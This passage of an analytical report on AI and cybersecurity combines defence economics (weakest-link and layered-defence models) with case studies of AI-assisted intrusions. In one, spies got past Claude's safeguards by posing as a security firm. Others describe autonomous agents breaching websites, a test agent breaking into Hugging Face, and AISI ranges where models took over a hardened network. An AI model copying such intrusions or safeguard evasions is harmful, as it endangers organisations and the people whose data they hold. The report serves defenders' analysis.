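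Anthropic says the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to checking and repairing them. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly. Firms repairing their own code moved faster, and used another Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. In August, Anthropic launched a $35 million fund for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

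AI can write fixes too, but not yet reliably enough to remove the bottleneck. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models of mid-2026 to repair six serious and complex flaws. The models seldom blocked every known exploit for a flaw without breaking something else. Some fixes passed the tests but left the underlying fault in place. The models would presumably have done better on simpler flaws, and newer models may do better on these. Still, a maintainer who has to check each fix by hand saves less time than the model's speed suggests.

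Some fixes also need many organisations to act together. Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, expects this to happen more often as people use AI to examine the same underlying code, because many products may contain the same flaw. If one vendor publishes its fix early, attackers learn about a flaw that the other vendors' customers still have.

### A weakness that no organisation can patch alone

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, unlike the wolfSSL flaw, which was a mistake in one library's code.

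Basic protections can't repair a weakness in a cryptographic method. A company could install every update, issue hardware keys to all its staff and close every unused port, and its encrypted connections would still be vulnerable if they relied on that method. Correct code would not help, because the flaw is in the method itself. The company would have to switch to a different method, and very few organisations could design a safe one themselves.

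A replacement already exists. NIST, the American standards agency, has published standards for post-quantum cryptography, which cryptographers designed to withstand future quantum computers. These standards use different mathematics, and the two companies say the weaknesses do not affect them. The design work is a best-shot good, because a few experts did it once for everybody.

Adoption is harder to share because both ends of a connection have to support the new method. The connection is only as safe as whichever end is further behind. Large providers can still handle much of the switch for their customers. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) commits eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, to helping others switch. These companies run many of the world's cloud services and make its main browsers and phones, so their decisions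 can protect many users at once. But even Anthropic and OpenAI, which brought their plans forward by years, don't expect to finish until the first half of 2027. Switching also doesn't protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded.

The severity of the weaknesses is hard to judge because the companies are withholding their methods and haven't named the affected algorithms. They say there is no immediate threat to the public. The case does support searching for weaknesses early, since a few well-equipped teams were able to warn everyone else. But defenders may not have long to act on the warning, because if two companies could make such discoveries within months, a third laboratory with less interest in defence might too.

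### A fix protects only those who install it

The main objection to relying on shared defence is that every organisation using the software still has to install each fix. Even if the fix itself is a best-shot good, the protection it gives depends on the weakest link in installing it. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers have released a fix, and acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee wide installation. Murphy and Stone's trailing-edge organisations, which are slow to install patches, benefit least from better work upstream.

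Suppose a bank and nine suppliers have connected systems, and each has an independent 90% chance of installing a fix in time. On average, nine of the ten are protected, but the chance that all ten are is only 35%. A better upstream team can't raise that chance by finding more flaws.

Releasing a fix can even harm those who don't install it, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to locate the flaw. A simple calculation, which is new here, shows when a release still reduces the total harm. Let p be the chance that attackers would have found and used the flaw anyway, r the chance that they use it once the fix is public, and u the share of organisations that install the fix in time. The release reduces the expected number of organisations exposed to attack if

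u > 1 − p/r

With p at 20% and r at 80%, more than 75% of organisations have to install the fix. If AI raises p to 60%, that threshold falls to 25%. If AI also raises r to 100%, so that attackers use every published fix, the threshold is still only 40%. Keeping quiet about a flaw makes less sense when attackers are likely to find it anyway. Attack uplift can therefore strengthen the case for fixing flaws upstream, even though many users will be slow to install the fixes.

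Shared defence works best where users don't have to do anything. When a cloud provider repairs its own servers, every customer gets the fix at once. Automatic updates require almost as little from users. If they raised each firm's chance of installing the fix in time from 90% to 99%, the chance that the bank and all its suppliers were protected would rise from 35% to 90%.

Finding flaws before release is better still, because there is no patch for users to install or for attackers to study. Murphy and Stone cite a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that Google used AI to find before it reached the public. This approach could eventually make new software much safer, but it won't repair the old software that a manufacturer's machines already depend on.

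## Whether real defences fail at their weakest point

The four positions differ first on how the defences inside a single organisation fit together. If one weak point is enough for an intruder to succeed, fixing that point is the top priority. If the intruder must still get past several barriers, every barrier matters, and so does the intruder's skill at getting past them.

### Locks, alarms and blacklists

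In *The Weakest Link Fallacy*, the computer scientist Hoepman argues that the saying "a system is only as secure as its weakest link" is wrong. Engineers build spare capacity into well-designed systems, so that a plane, for example, can still land after losing an engine. A house may have an alarm as well as locks, so a burglar who gets past the worst lock still faces the alarm. A company runs a firewall, but it also monitors its network for traffic that gets through and installs antivirus software on each computer.

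Hoepman's best example is an electronic purse, a smart card that stores money. A criminal who breaks the card's protection can add to the balance. But the operator records every payment, so it can notice a balance that doesn't fit the card's history, or a card number that turns up in two distant places at once. It then adds the card's number to a blacklist in every card reader. Although the attack succeeded, the criminal can spend the money only for a short time.

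This fairly describes a good payment system, but Hoepman limits the claim to properly designed systems, and many organisations don't have them. Fewer than half of the businesses in the British survey used a second login factor anywhere. An alarm also protects only the systems connected to it. A firm can have four layers of defence in front of its main database and none in front of a forgotten test server that holds a copy of the same data.

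### An attacker who needs only one front

Extra barriers cost money, and the defender has to spread that money against an opponent who can strike anywhere. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, model a defender who must hold every front against an attacker who needs to win only one. On each front, the defender's chance of holding equals the defender's share of what the two sides spend there. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2010), in *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks*, set out the solution in full. If there are n fronts, safety is worth v_D to the defender and a break-in is worth v_A to the attacker, the defender always fights as long as

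v_D ≥ (n − 1) · v_A

Below that threshold, the defender sometimes surrenders, which means spending nothing on any front.

With four fronts, a defender's prize (v_D) of 200 and an attacker's prize (v_A) of 40, the defender spends about 16 on each front and the attacker about 3. The defender then has a five-in-six chance of holding each front, but the attacker still breaks in somewhere 52% of the time. If AI halves the cost of attacking, both sides choose exactly as they would if the attacker's prize had doubled to 80. The defender then surrenders one time in six, and the chance of a break-in rises to 74%. The largest number of fronts this defender can protect without ever surrendering falls from six to three.

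In that model, both sides choose at the same time. Deurlington (2024), in *Essays in Security Economics*, lets the attacker see the defences first. The defender then never surrenders completely and may spend enough to deter every attack. With the numbers above (the calculation is new here), the defender does best to spend 40 on each front, and no attack comes. If attack costs halve, deterrence would take 320 in total, more than the 200 at stake, so the defender cuts spending to 2.5 on each front and suffers a break-in 94% of the time. Defences can therefore collapse suddenly, as the music store's did, even when the defender isn't closing a list of routes one by one.

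Deurlington's defender also decides how many people may open a valuable database. People with access can do more useful work, but an attacker could deceive any of them. The defender benefits from allowing more access when its stake is large compared with the attacker's, after accounting for both sides' costs. Cheaper attacks are therefore a reason to let fewer people in, which is less convenient for a firm but may not require a new security product.

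### Adding spare parts

Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, bring in the redundancy that Hoepman has in mind. In their model, a system has several parts, and the defender must keep all of them. A weakest-link part falls if the attacker wins any of its points, while a best-shot part falls only if the attacker wins all of its points. Whoever spends more at a point wins it outright. The defender's relative strength is

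α = v_D / (v_A · E)

where E is the system's exposure. A weakest-link part with five points adds 5 to the exposure, and a best-shot part with five points adds only 1/5.

The attacker sometimes stays away when α is above 1, and the defender sometimes leaves the whole system unguarded when α is below 1. The attacker never attacks more than one part at a time. The chance of a break-in, derived from this solution, is 1/(2α) when α is at least 1 and 1 − α/2 when α is below 1.

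Their example system has three weakest-link parts with two points each and two best-shot parts with five points each, so its exposure is 6.4. The percentages below are new calculations that assume the defender has ten times as much at stake as the attacker. In the second row, the defender has duplicated each of the six weak points, so an attacker must win both copies.

| System | Exposure | Chance of break-in | After attack costs halve |
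|---|---|---|---|
| Six single points of failure | 6.4 | 32% | 61% |
| Each of the six duplicated | 3.4 | 17% | 34% |

Cheaper attacks roughly double the risk in both rows, but the system with duplicates is about as safe after attack costs fall as the original was before. This comparison doesn't include the price of the duplicates.

Where a defender adds spares also matters. *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems* (Hausken, 2007) finds that, other things equal, a defender prefers spares for each part to a second copy of the whole system. If a system needs two parts and each copy of a part independently fails 10% of the time, separate spares reduce the system's failure rate to 2.0%, while a complete second system reduces it to 3.6%. Separate spares do better because any working copy of the first part can be used with any working copy of the second.

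Real people follow these models only loosely. Kovenock and colleagues had 96 students play attacker and defender over four fronts. When the higher spender won a front outright, attackers struck one front or none more than 80% of the time, as theory predicts. Under Clark and Konrad's rules, theory predicts that attackers will spread their spending evenly over all four fronts, but they attacked every front less than 30% of the time and concentrated on a single one almost 45% of the time. Both sides also spent more than predicted. But when the attacker's prize doubled, attackers spent more, defenders spent less and attackers won more often, all as predicted. The drop in defenders' spending is worrying because it adds to the direct harm from uplift.

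### Counting routes and layers

Once the defences are in place, the chance of a break-in depends on how many routes there are and how many layers each one has. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use the same two steps as Murray and colleagues, one for successive layers and one for alternative routes. For independent routes and layers, the steps combine into

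chance of a breach = 1 − Π(1 − Πp)

where p is the chance of passing one layer. The inner product runs over the layers on a route and the outer one over the routes.

The example in the table is new. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI can now help attackers at several stages of an intrusion, so the example raises their chance of success at every layer at once.

| Defence | Chance of passing each layer | Breach before | Breach after | Ratio |
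|---|---|---|---|---|
| One route, one layer | 0.9, rising to 1 | 90% | 100% | 1.1 |
| One route, four layers | 0.1, rising to 0.3 | 0.01% | 0.81% | 81 |
| 20 routes, four layers each | 0.1, rising to 0.3 | 0.2% | 15% | 75 |

Attackers already pass the single layer nine times in ten, so it can't get much worse. The four layers let through one attack in 10,000 before the uplift and 81 in 10,000 after it. Uplift therefore increases break-ins by a far larger proportion where defences are layered, but it adds more break-ins against the single layer, with ten extra per 100 attacks compared with 0.8 for the four layers.

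Which of these matters depends on the value at stake. The extra expected loss is larger behind the four layers if they guard something worth more than 12.5 times as much as what the single layer guards. The gap in value between a bank's payment system and a café's booking page is easily that large. The comparison also depends on the number of routes. With 20 well-protected routes, the absolute rise is almost 15 points, which is more than the single weak layer could add.

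Murray and colleagues' estimates give some reason to doubt that AI will weaken layered defences so much. In their ransomware models, more capable AI greatly increased the number of successful attacks by each group targeting small firms, but only modestly increased the number by each group targeting large firms, which usually have more layers. Most of those estimates came from simulated experts, but they still cast doubt on the 81-fold figure's assumption that AI improves the attacker's chances by the same factor at every layer. If the attacker's chance of success stayed at 0.1 at one of the four layers, the overall rise would be 27-fold, and if it stayed at 0.1 at two layers, the rise would be ninefold.

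### Layers that fail together

Multiplying separate figures for each layer can make a defence look far stronger than it is if the layers tend to fail together. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out correlation between stages.

*Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019) accounts for dependence between layers with a factor f. If each of n layers alone fails with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is f^(n−1) · pⁿ. When f is 3, an attacker who has passed one layer is three times as likely to pass the next, and four layers with p = 0.1 let through 27 attacks in 10,000 instead of one. When f is 10, the maximum for p = 0.1, an attacker who passes the first layer passes them all, so four layers stop no more attacks than one.

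A fault shared by all the layers can become the weakest link in a layered defence. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of getting through each of four independent layers, and a 1% chance of obtaining an administrator's password that switches off all four. The overall chance of getting through is then 1.01%, about a hundred times what it would be without the password, and almost all of it comes from the password. Raising the chance at each layer to 30% increases the total to only 1.8%. If AI also raises the chance of obtaining the password to 10%, the total rises to 10.7%.

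Layers can also fail together without any common fault, because some attackers are much better than others. Suppose one attacker in ten is an expert who passes each layer 60% of the time, and the rest pass each layer about 4% of the time. The average pass rate per layer is still 10%, but the experts get through all four layers 13% of the time, which raises the overall success rate from 0.01% to 1.3%. If AI made every attacker as good as these experts, the overall success rate would be 13%.

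### Buying time

Lohn distinguishes two ways of using layers. In a blockade, at least one layer has to hold. In a strategy of delay, every layer can be breakable, as long as together they hold long enough for the defender to find and remove the intruder. A burglar alarm fits the delay strategy, since it is useful only if somebody responds.

In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2026) examines how AI would affect both strategies. Most mass attacks today repeat the same attempt, so defences that stop one copy usually stop the rest. AI could make each attempt different. Against the four layers, each with a 10% chance of failing, a single attempt has a 0.01% chance of success. A thousand identical attempts have about the same chance, but 10,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance that at least one succeeds.

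A few more layers can make up for many more attempts. If attackers pass each layer one time in ten, adding a fifth layer offsets a tenfold increase in independent attempts, and adding a sixth as well offsets a hundredfold increase. Lohn considers this good news for defenders, who can't keep adding layers without slowing down everyone's work.

For a strategy of delay, let τ be the time an intruder needs to get past each of n barriers, and λ the rate at which the defender detects intruders. The chance of passing every barrier unnoticed is

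e^(−λτn)

Suppose an intruder must get past five barriers, each of which takes a day, and the defender needs a day on average to notice the intrusion. The table shows the formula's results for faster attackers.

| Change in speed | Chance of passing all five barriers unnoticed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| Attacker twice as fast | 8% |
| Attacker ten times as fast | 61% |
| Both sides ten times as fast | 0.7% |

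If both sides become ten times as fast, the attacker's chance of success per attempt stays the same. Each attacker has time for ten times as many attempts, but three more barriers would more than make up for that. It is much more dangerous if only the attacker becomes ten times as fast, because the defender would then need 50 barriers or detection that is ten times as quick to compensate.

Lohn's earlier paper also gives a rule of thumb for defenders who repair broken barriers as they find them. The number of barriers must exceed the time the defender takes to discover an intruder divided by the time the intruder takes to break a barrier. Equifax took 76 days to notice its intruders. If they had needed a day to break each barrier, Equifax would have needed more than 76 barriers, while a company that noticed them within a day could have managed with two.

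AI may not speed up attackers as much as the extreme rows suggest. Lohn points out that software already scans networks automatically, that phishers have to wait for a person to respond, and that encrypting a disk takes the same time whoever gives the command. Intruders often move slowly to avoid setting off alerts. Defenders can also slow attackers down, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions or by locking an account after several failed logins.

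The last of Lohn's models adds attackers who learn. Once an attacker has found a way past a barrier, it stays open to that attacker until the defender notices and repairs everything. Let p be the chance of breaking a barrier on one try, d the chance that the defender detects a given try, and N the number of attackers. When p and d are small, the defence is viable only if

n · d / p − ln(N) > 1

Because of the logarithm, the number of attackers matters little. If there are 15 barriers that each take about 20 tries to get past, and each try has a 5% chance of being detected, 100,000 attackers together have less than a 5% chance of even one breach.

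Lohn shows that doubling the number of barriers, the number of tries each one takes or the rate of detection would cut this chance to about one in a hundred million. Doubling the number of attackers would raise the chance of a breach to only about 9%. But if AI halved the number of tries needed for each barrier, or halved the chance of detection, at least one breach would be practically certain. Layered defences can therefore withstand many more attackers, but they are vulnerable to attackers who become more skilled or harder to detect.

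Recent tests suggest that AI has improved attackers' skill more than their stealth. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time on individual tasks in attacking networks and in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that involved evading detection, it scored 52%, barely above the earlier model's 51%. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. These test scores don't measure the chance of evading a real security team. But if AI has helped attackers least with evading detection, defenders have good reason to make detection their next layer.

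### How to tell which rule applies

An organisation can test whether the weakest-link rule applies to a particular system, such as its customer database, by giving hired testers an ordinary employee's password and asking them to reach it. If they meet no other barrier, the rule applies to that database, and every employee with a password is a route to it. If they meet three more barriers, multiplying the attacker's chances of passing each one is closer to the truth, and the organisation has a good deal to lose from attackers who get better at each step.

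The testers can then repeat the exercise with an administrator's password. Barriers that all fail at once should count as a single layer, however many products they involve. So should barriers that depend on one supplier's software or one login system.

Timing the exercise shows whether the barriers delay intruders long enough for the security team to stop them. If the testers need two days to reach the database and the team notices on the third, the barriers have only postponed the loss. If the team notices within hours, even weak barriers may be enough, as long as someone is on duty at night and at weekends to remove the intruder.

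Records of past incidents can also help show whether layers work. If they do, the records should include many intruders who passed one barrier and very few who passed them all. An organisation with no record of partial intrusions may have only one layer, or may not be monitoring for intrusions.

The weakest-link rule can hold for a group of organisations only if a breach of one harms them all, as when an intruder enters a private network that they share. *Blue versus Red*, by Fultz and Grossklags, calls such networks tightly coupled. In a loosely coupled network, members can suffer different fates, as when a spammer takes over only the least protected computers.

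Systems in the same building can differ in whether a single failure is enough to breach them. A hospital might keep patient records behind four layers of defence and run an old appointment server behind one. If testers can't get from the server to the records, a breach of the server leaves all four layers around the records in place. If they can, the server is a second route to the records, and the hospital has to count the layers on that route as well.

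## What attackers using AI have got through so far

If a hospital has a forgotten appointment server that leads to patient records, that route is open to intruders with or without AI. AI could cause more break-ins by helping more intruders use open routes, or by getting them through routes that the hospital had properly closed. Recorded intrusions and controlled tests both provide evidence about which is happening, if a route counts as open whenever a basic protection would have closed it.

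### Six hundred firewalls

In early 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal or very small group broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. A firewall filters traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. Anyone on the internet could reach these firewalls' management ports, and the attacker logged in by trying common passwords on accounts that didn't require a second login factor. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business AWS, reports no sign that the attacker exploited a flaw in the firewalls' software.

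The campaign ran from 11 January to 18 February and broke into an average of about 15 firewalls a day. AWS rates the attacker's own skill as low to medium. The attacker used commercial AI services to write a large collection of tools, as well as attack plans with expected success rates and time estimates. Inside some networks, the attacker stole every user's login details and targeted the backups, which is a common step before ransomware.

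The attacker had much less success with anything harder. In notes, the attacker recorded repeated failures because victims had patched services or closed ports, and described one victim's key systems as well protected. When a planned step failed, the attacker usually couldn't fix it or think of another, and moved on to an easier target.

Every known break-in relied on a missing basic protection, and patches and closed ports turned the attacker away, which supports the case for putting basic protections first. The same firewalls also support the expectation that easier attacks will reach neglected organisations. Many of them had probably been just as badly protected a year earlier, and AWS believes an operation of this size would previously have taken a much larger and more skilled team.

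The two sides recommend the same remedy but disagree about whether AI changed the outcome. Software could scan the internet and guess passwords long before language models existed, so the attacker might have entered most of the firewalls without AI. But exploring each network afterwards used to take a skilled person. Suppose, with invented figures, that without AI the attacker would have entered 500 firewalls and had time to explore five networks, and that AI let them explore 50. AI would then have increased entries by only a fifth, but serious intrusions tenfold.

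AWS doesn't report how many of the firewalls other intruders had already entered, or how many the attacker tried without success. If criminals had been entering most of them for years, one more intruder made little difference to the owners, but if most had never been entered, AI probably led to break-ins that the owners had until then avoided by luck. The number of victims is also uncertain, because some organisations owned several of the firewalls, and some firewalls seem to have belonged to firms that manage networks for many customers.

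The campaign doesn't support the idea that attacks that take less effort can defeat defences that used to deter attackers. But the attacker was unskilled and used models from early 2026, so the idea could still be true for better attackers or later models.

### Spies who delegated the work

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a more capable attacker, a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss, the group got around Claude's safety features by posing as a cybersecurity firm testing defences, and Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself.

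The group used Claude in almost every stage of the attacks, from finding and exploiting flaws to moving through networks, collecting passwords and extracting data. Piscitello's *AI-orchestrated cyberespionage campaign* quotes Anthropic as confirming that the group gained access to high-value targets, including major technology companies.

If AI also saved 80 to 90% of the working hours, the same staff could handle five to ten times as many targets. That would matter even to a government, since good hackers are scarce. But AI may have done the quick, repetitive tasks and left the difficult ones to people, in which case the saving would be smaller.

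These victims had far more money for security than a typical small firm, and the attackers exploited flaws, not just weak passwords. This campaign is therefore more likely than the FortiGate case to be one where AI opened a route that had been closed. It doesn't prove that AI did so, because state-sponsored groups broke into large companies long before they had AI. One would also need to know whether patches for the flaws existed at the time, since prompt patching might then have kept the group out.

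### A hundred companies for $5,000

In autumn 2026, a Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents to target more than 1,200 websites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The agents broke into sites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere. The hacker wrote fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions, and the agents did nearly everything else. The Reuters account, published in Claims Journal as *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), draws on work by Snorre Fagerland of the security firm NorForge.

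Fagerland estimated that the AI cost about $5,000, or $50 per successful break-in and about $4 per site attempted. In the earlier example of the ten million small firms, attackers paid $500 or $50 per attack, but those figures included the work of turning access into money.

Successful break-ins typically took about 23 hours of probing. A hundred of them add up to 2,300 hours, which is more than a year's work for one person. The agents did this in about three weeks, while also trying and failing to break into some 1,100 other sites. Few people would spend 23 hours on an ordinary company's website without knowing whether it held anything valuable.

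The agents also showed some skill. At one large company, they found no weakness in the main public application, so they looked for the company's other systems. They found a control panel open to the internet and, after hours of trial and error, reported using a subtle flaw in it to take control of the server. An ordinary criminal might have missed the flaw. But a panel like that rarely needs to be reachable from the internet, so a basic protection could have blocked this route even if nobody knew about the flaw.

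How much harm the campaign did is less clear. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. Deere said it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the hacker had reached a standalone site with only product support information. The site involving the engine maker Cummins belonged to an outside supplier. In such cases, the weakest-link rule may hold for a company's websites but not for its most valuable systems.

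Other criminals have made money this way. The security firm Gambit documented a series of AI-driven break-ins at 25 companies, in which the attackers stole at least 600,000 credit card records. It also found that Russian-speaking extortionists used an AI coding tool to break into seven organisations.

### Where the agents got stuck

AI agents don't always do so well. In July 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, described a campaign in which an agent chose its own targets, collected attack tools and launched attacks without asking anyone. CybersecAsia's *Autonomous AI agent scans 460 targets, exposes hacking infrastructure after error* (2026) reports that the agent breached three organisations, which is less than 1% of the targets it scanned, compared with about 8% of the websites in the Deere case.

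The agent wasn't solely responsible for those three either. Unit 42 found that the confirmed damage came from work the hacker did by hand. According to Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking*, the fully automatic phase initially stalled at systems that required a login.

*Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* describes another campaign from 2026, aimed mainly at Taiwan and Indonesia. The agents tried a list of well-known flaws, one of which dates from 2014. One agent wrongly reported a success, and others then wasted more than 27 follow-up attempts on it. The campaign had a few real successes, including control of a university's campus card system.

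At the European Commission, an attack involving a publicly available AI tool reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements for more than ten days. The response may have caused part of the disruption, because the Commission took several services offline as a precaution, according to Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*. The attack also exposed names and email addresses from the Commission's training site, according to Kovacs (2026), in *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation*. The Commission's investigation was still open in late November, and the case can't be used as evidence for either side until it is clear how the attackers got in.

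| Campaign | Way in | Targets tried | Breached | Would basic protections have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FortiGate, early 2026 | Exposed ports, weak passwords | Unknown | Over 600 firewalls | Yes |
| Espionage, 2025 | Flaws that Claude found and exploited | About 30 | Some | Unclear |
| Company websites, autumn 2026 | Various website weaknesses | Over 1,200 | Over 100 companies | In some cases |
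| Unit 42's case, mid-2026 | Seven flaws, using collected attack tools | About 460 | 3 organisations | Probably |
| European Commission, autumn 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | 1 organisation | Unclear |

The NCSC, which hears about many more cases than researchers publish, thinks nearly all of what it has seen was preventable. It reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses involved were new. The agency says the tools are fast and cheap and search exhaustively, and that a forgotten password or key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now turn up in minutes.

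That description fits the argument that AI matters because it makes attacks easier, as well as the argument for basic security. An exposed key does no harm until an attacker finds it, which might take years. The owner's mistake was the same before and after attackers had AI, but it did harm only afterwards.

Even strong AI models tend to use easy ways into a system. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. In one incident, an agent that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. These incidents involved no criminals, but they support the expectation that a skilled attacker will use an easy way in when there is one.

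But this evidence is biased towards attackers who make mistakes. Amazon found the FortiGate attacker's plans on a server that anyone could read. Fagerland found the website hacker by searching for attack software that its users had accidentally left exposed, and similar mistakes exposed the campaigns against Asian targets. Attackers who make such mistakes are probably less skilled than those who don't, and less likely to get through a closed route, so published cases may understate what the best attackers do with AI.

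### A hardened network in the laboratory

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, runs them against simulated company networks known as cyber ranges. These tests avoid the bias towards careless criminals because AISI chooses both the attacker and the defences.

AISI's first such network, The Last Ones, was small and weakly defended. Taking it over required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Claude Mythos became the first model to complete all 32. It did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model averaged 16.

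*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version of Claude Mythos succeeded in six of ten attempts. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) notes that some sceptics thought the alarm about the model was overdone, arguing that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests. That argument is more relevant to whether Anthropic's model was special than to how capable AI had become, since a second model with similar skill makes it easier for attackers to get hold of one.

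AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder network. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it and the NCSC reviewed the design. The network represented a company doing sensitive research. It had separate corporate, management and research systems, encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators, and software that watched each machine for attacks. AISI had deliberately built a way into its earlier networks for models to find, but did not do so for this one.

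AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that two OpenAI models took control of the research systems in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the number of runs and their cost.

| Reported in 2026 | Network | Model | Successful runs | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Weakly defended | Claude Mythos, early version | 3 of 10 | – |
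| May | Weakly defended | Claude Mythos, newer version | 6 of 10 | – |
| December | Hardened | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| December | Hardened | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 |
| December | Hardened | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate for the model as low as about 78%. Even at that rate, the cost of running the model would deter hardly anyone from attacking a company with valuable research.

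AISI gave the models only a goal, and they also formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had seen none of this in its earlier ranges. The FortiGate attacker had failed at this kind of work. A model that keeps experimenting might threaten even a company with closed ports and current patches, which is safe from attackers who give up when a plan fails.

AISI says the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI reserves that level for models that can, without human help, either write working zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world critical systems or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal.

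### What the test left out

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the models refuse requests to carry out attacks. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alerts. One set of Windows protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.

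A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models a better start than AISI intended. They could make their traffic look as if it came from inside the network and reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on the outer edge.

Suppose the outer layer would have stopped nine runs in ten. An attacker who could keep trying would then have needed about ten runs on average, costing about $1,700 at $168 each. This assumes that the runs are independent and that nobody notices the failures. If the outer layer would have stopped every run, more runs would not have helped.

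The absence of defenders probably matters more. Lohn's formula for delay gives an intruder's chance of getting through unnoticed if a security team is equally likely to spot them at any moment. The table is a new calculation that applies this formula to the running times from the test, which had a median of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. The fastest run took 5.3 hours.

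| Average time for defenders to notice | GPT-6 Astra, median run | GPT-6.2 Astra, median run | Fastest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 17% | 53% | 80% |
| 4 hours | Under 0.1% | 2% | 27% |
| 1 hour | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 0.5% |

If a team takes a day to notice an attack, the newer model's extra speed triples its chance of finishing before the team notices. A team that takes an hour would stop almost every run. The real chances could be higher if a model worked more quietly, although the NCSC finds that the AI tools criminals now use are noisy and easy to detect.

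Noticing an intruder helps only if somebody acts on it. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes how human testers from CISA broke into a water facility and a government organisation in 2026. The water facility quickly isolated them, while the government organisation failed to act on its alerts. AISI's test is a better guide to what would happen at an organisation like the government one than at one like the water facility.

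Real networks can also be easier to attack than Zero Energy. AISI's network was small and new, with no employees to deceive and none of the old systems that most companies accumulate. But it also lacked the cloud services that most companies now rely on to manage logins and security, so its results are hard to apply to those companies.

Irregular had concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, but the model then beat Zero Energy every time. The results may reflect different standards of hardening, since Zero Energy lacked some protections and the models started with extra access. They therefore don't show that these models can defeat every defence, but it is no longer safe to assume that AI can only get into neglected networks. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says the progress of leading models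 changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

### Why the laboratory is ahead of the criminals

Published intrusions mostly involve open routes, while the best models can get through at least some closed ones in tests. One explanation is that it takes time before attackers can use the best models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026 with its safeguards on, and the NCSC says attackers largely rely on cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy. If criminals can't get anything better than models like Sol, hardened networks may be safe for now.

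Another explanation is that criminals don't need anything better. An attacker who can break into 100 companies for $5,000 has little reason to study a hardened one. If this is right, closed routes will stay safe as long as plenty of open ones remain, except at organisations that a particular attacker wants to reach, such as the targets of the espionage campaign.

If delay is the reason hardened organisations have not yet suffered, they will start to suffer as capable models spread, even if everyone else stays as careless as before. If the reason is that attackers still have easier routes open elsewhere, the danger to hardened organisations will grow as others improve their basic protections. Both explanations could be true, and a well-protected bank has reason to prepare in either case.

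### Whether the totals have risen

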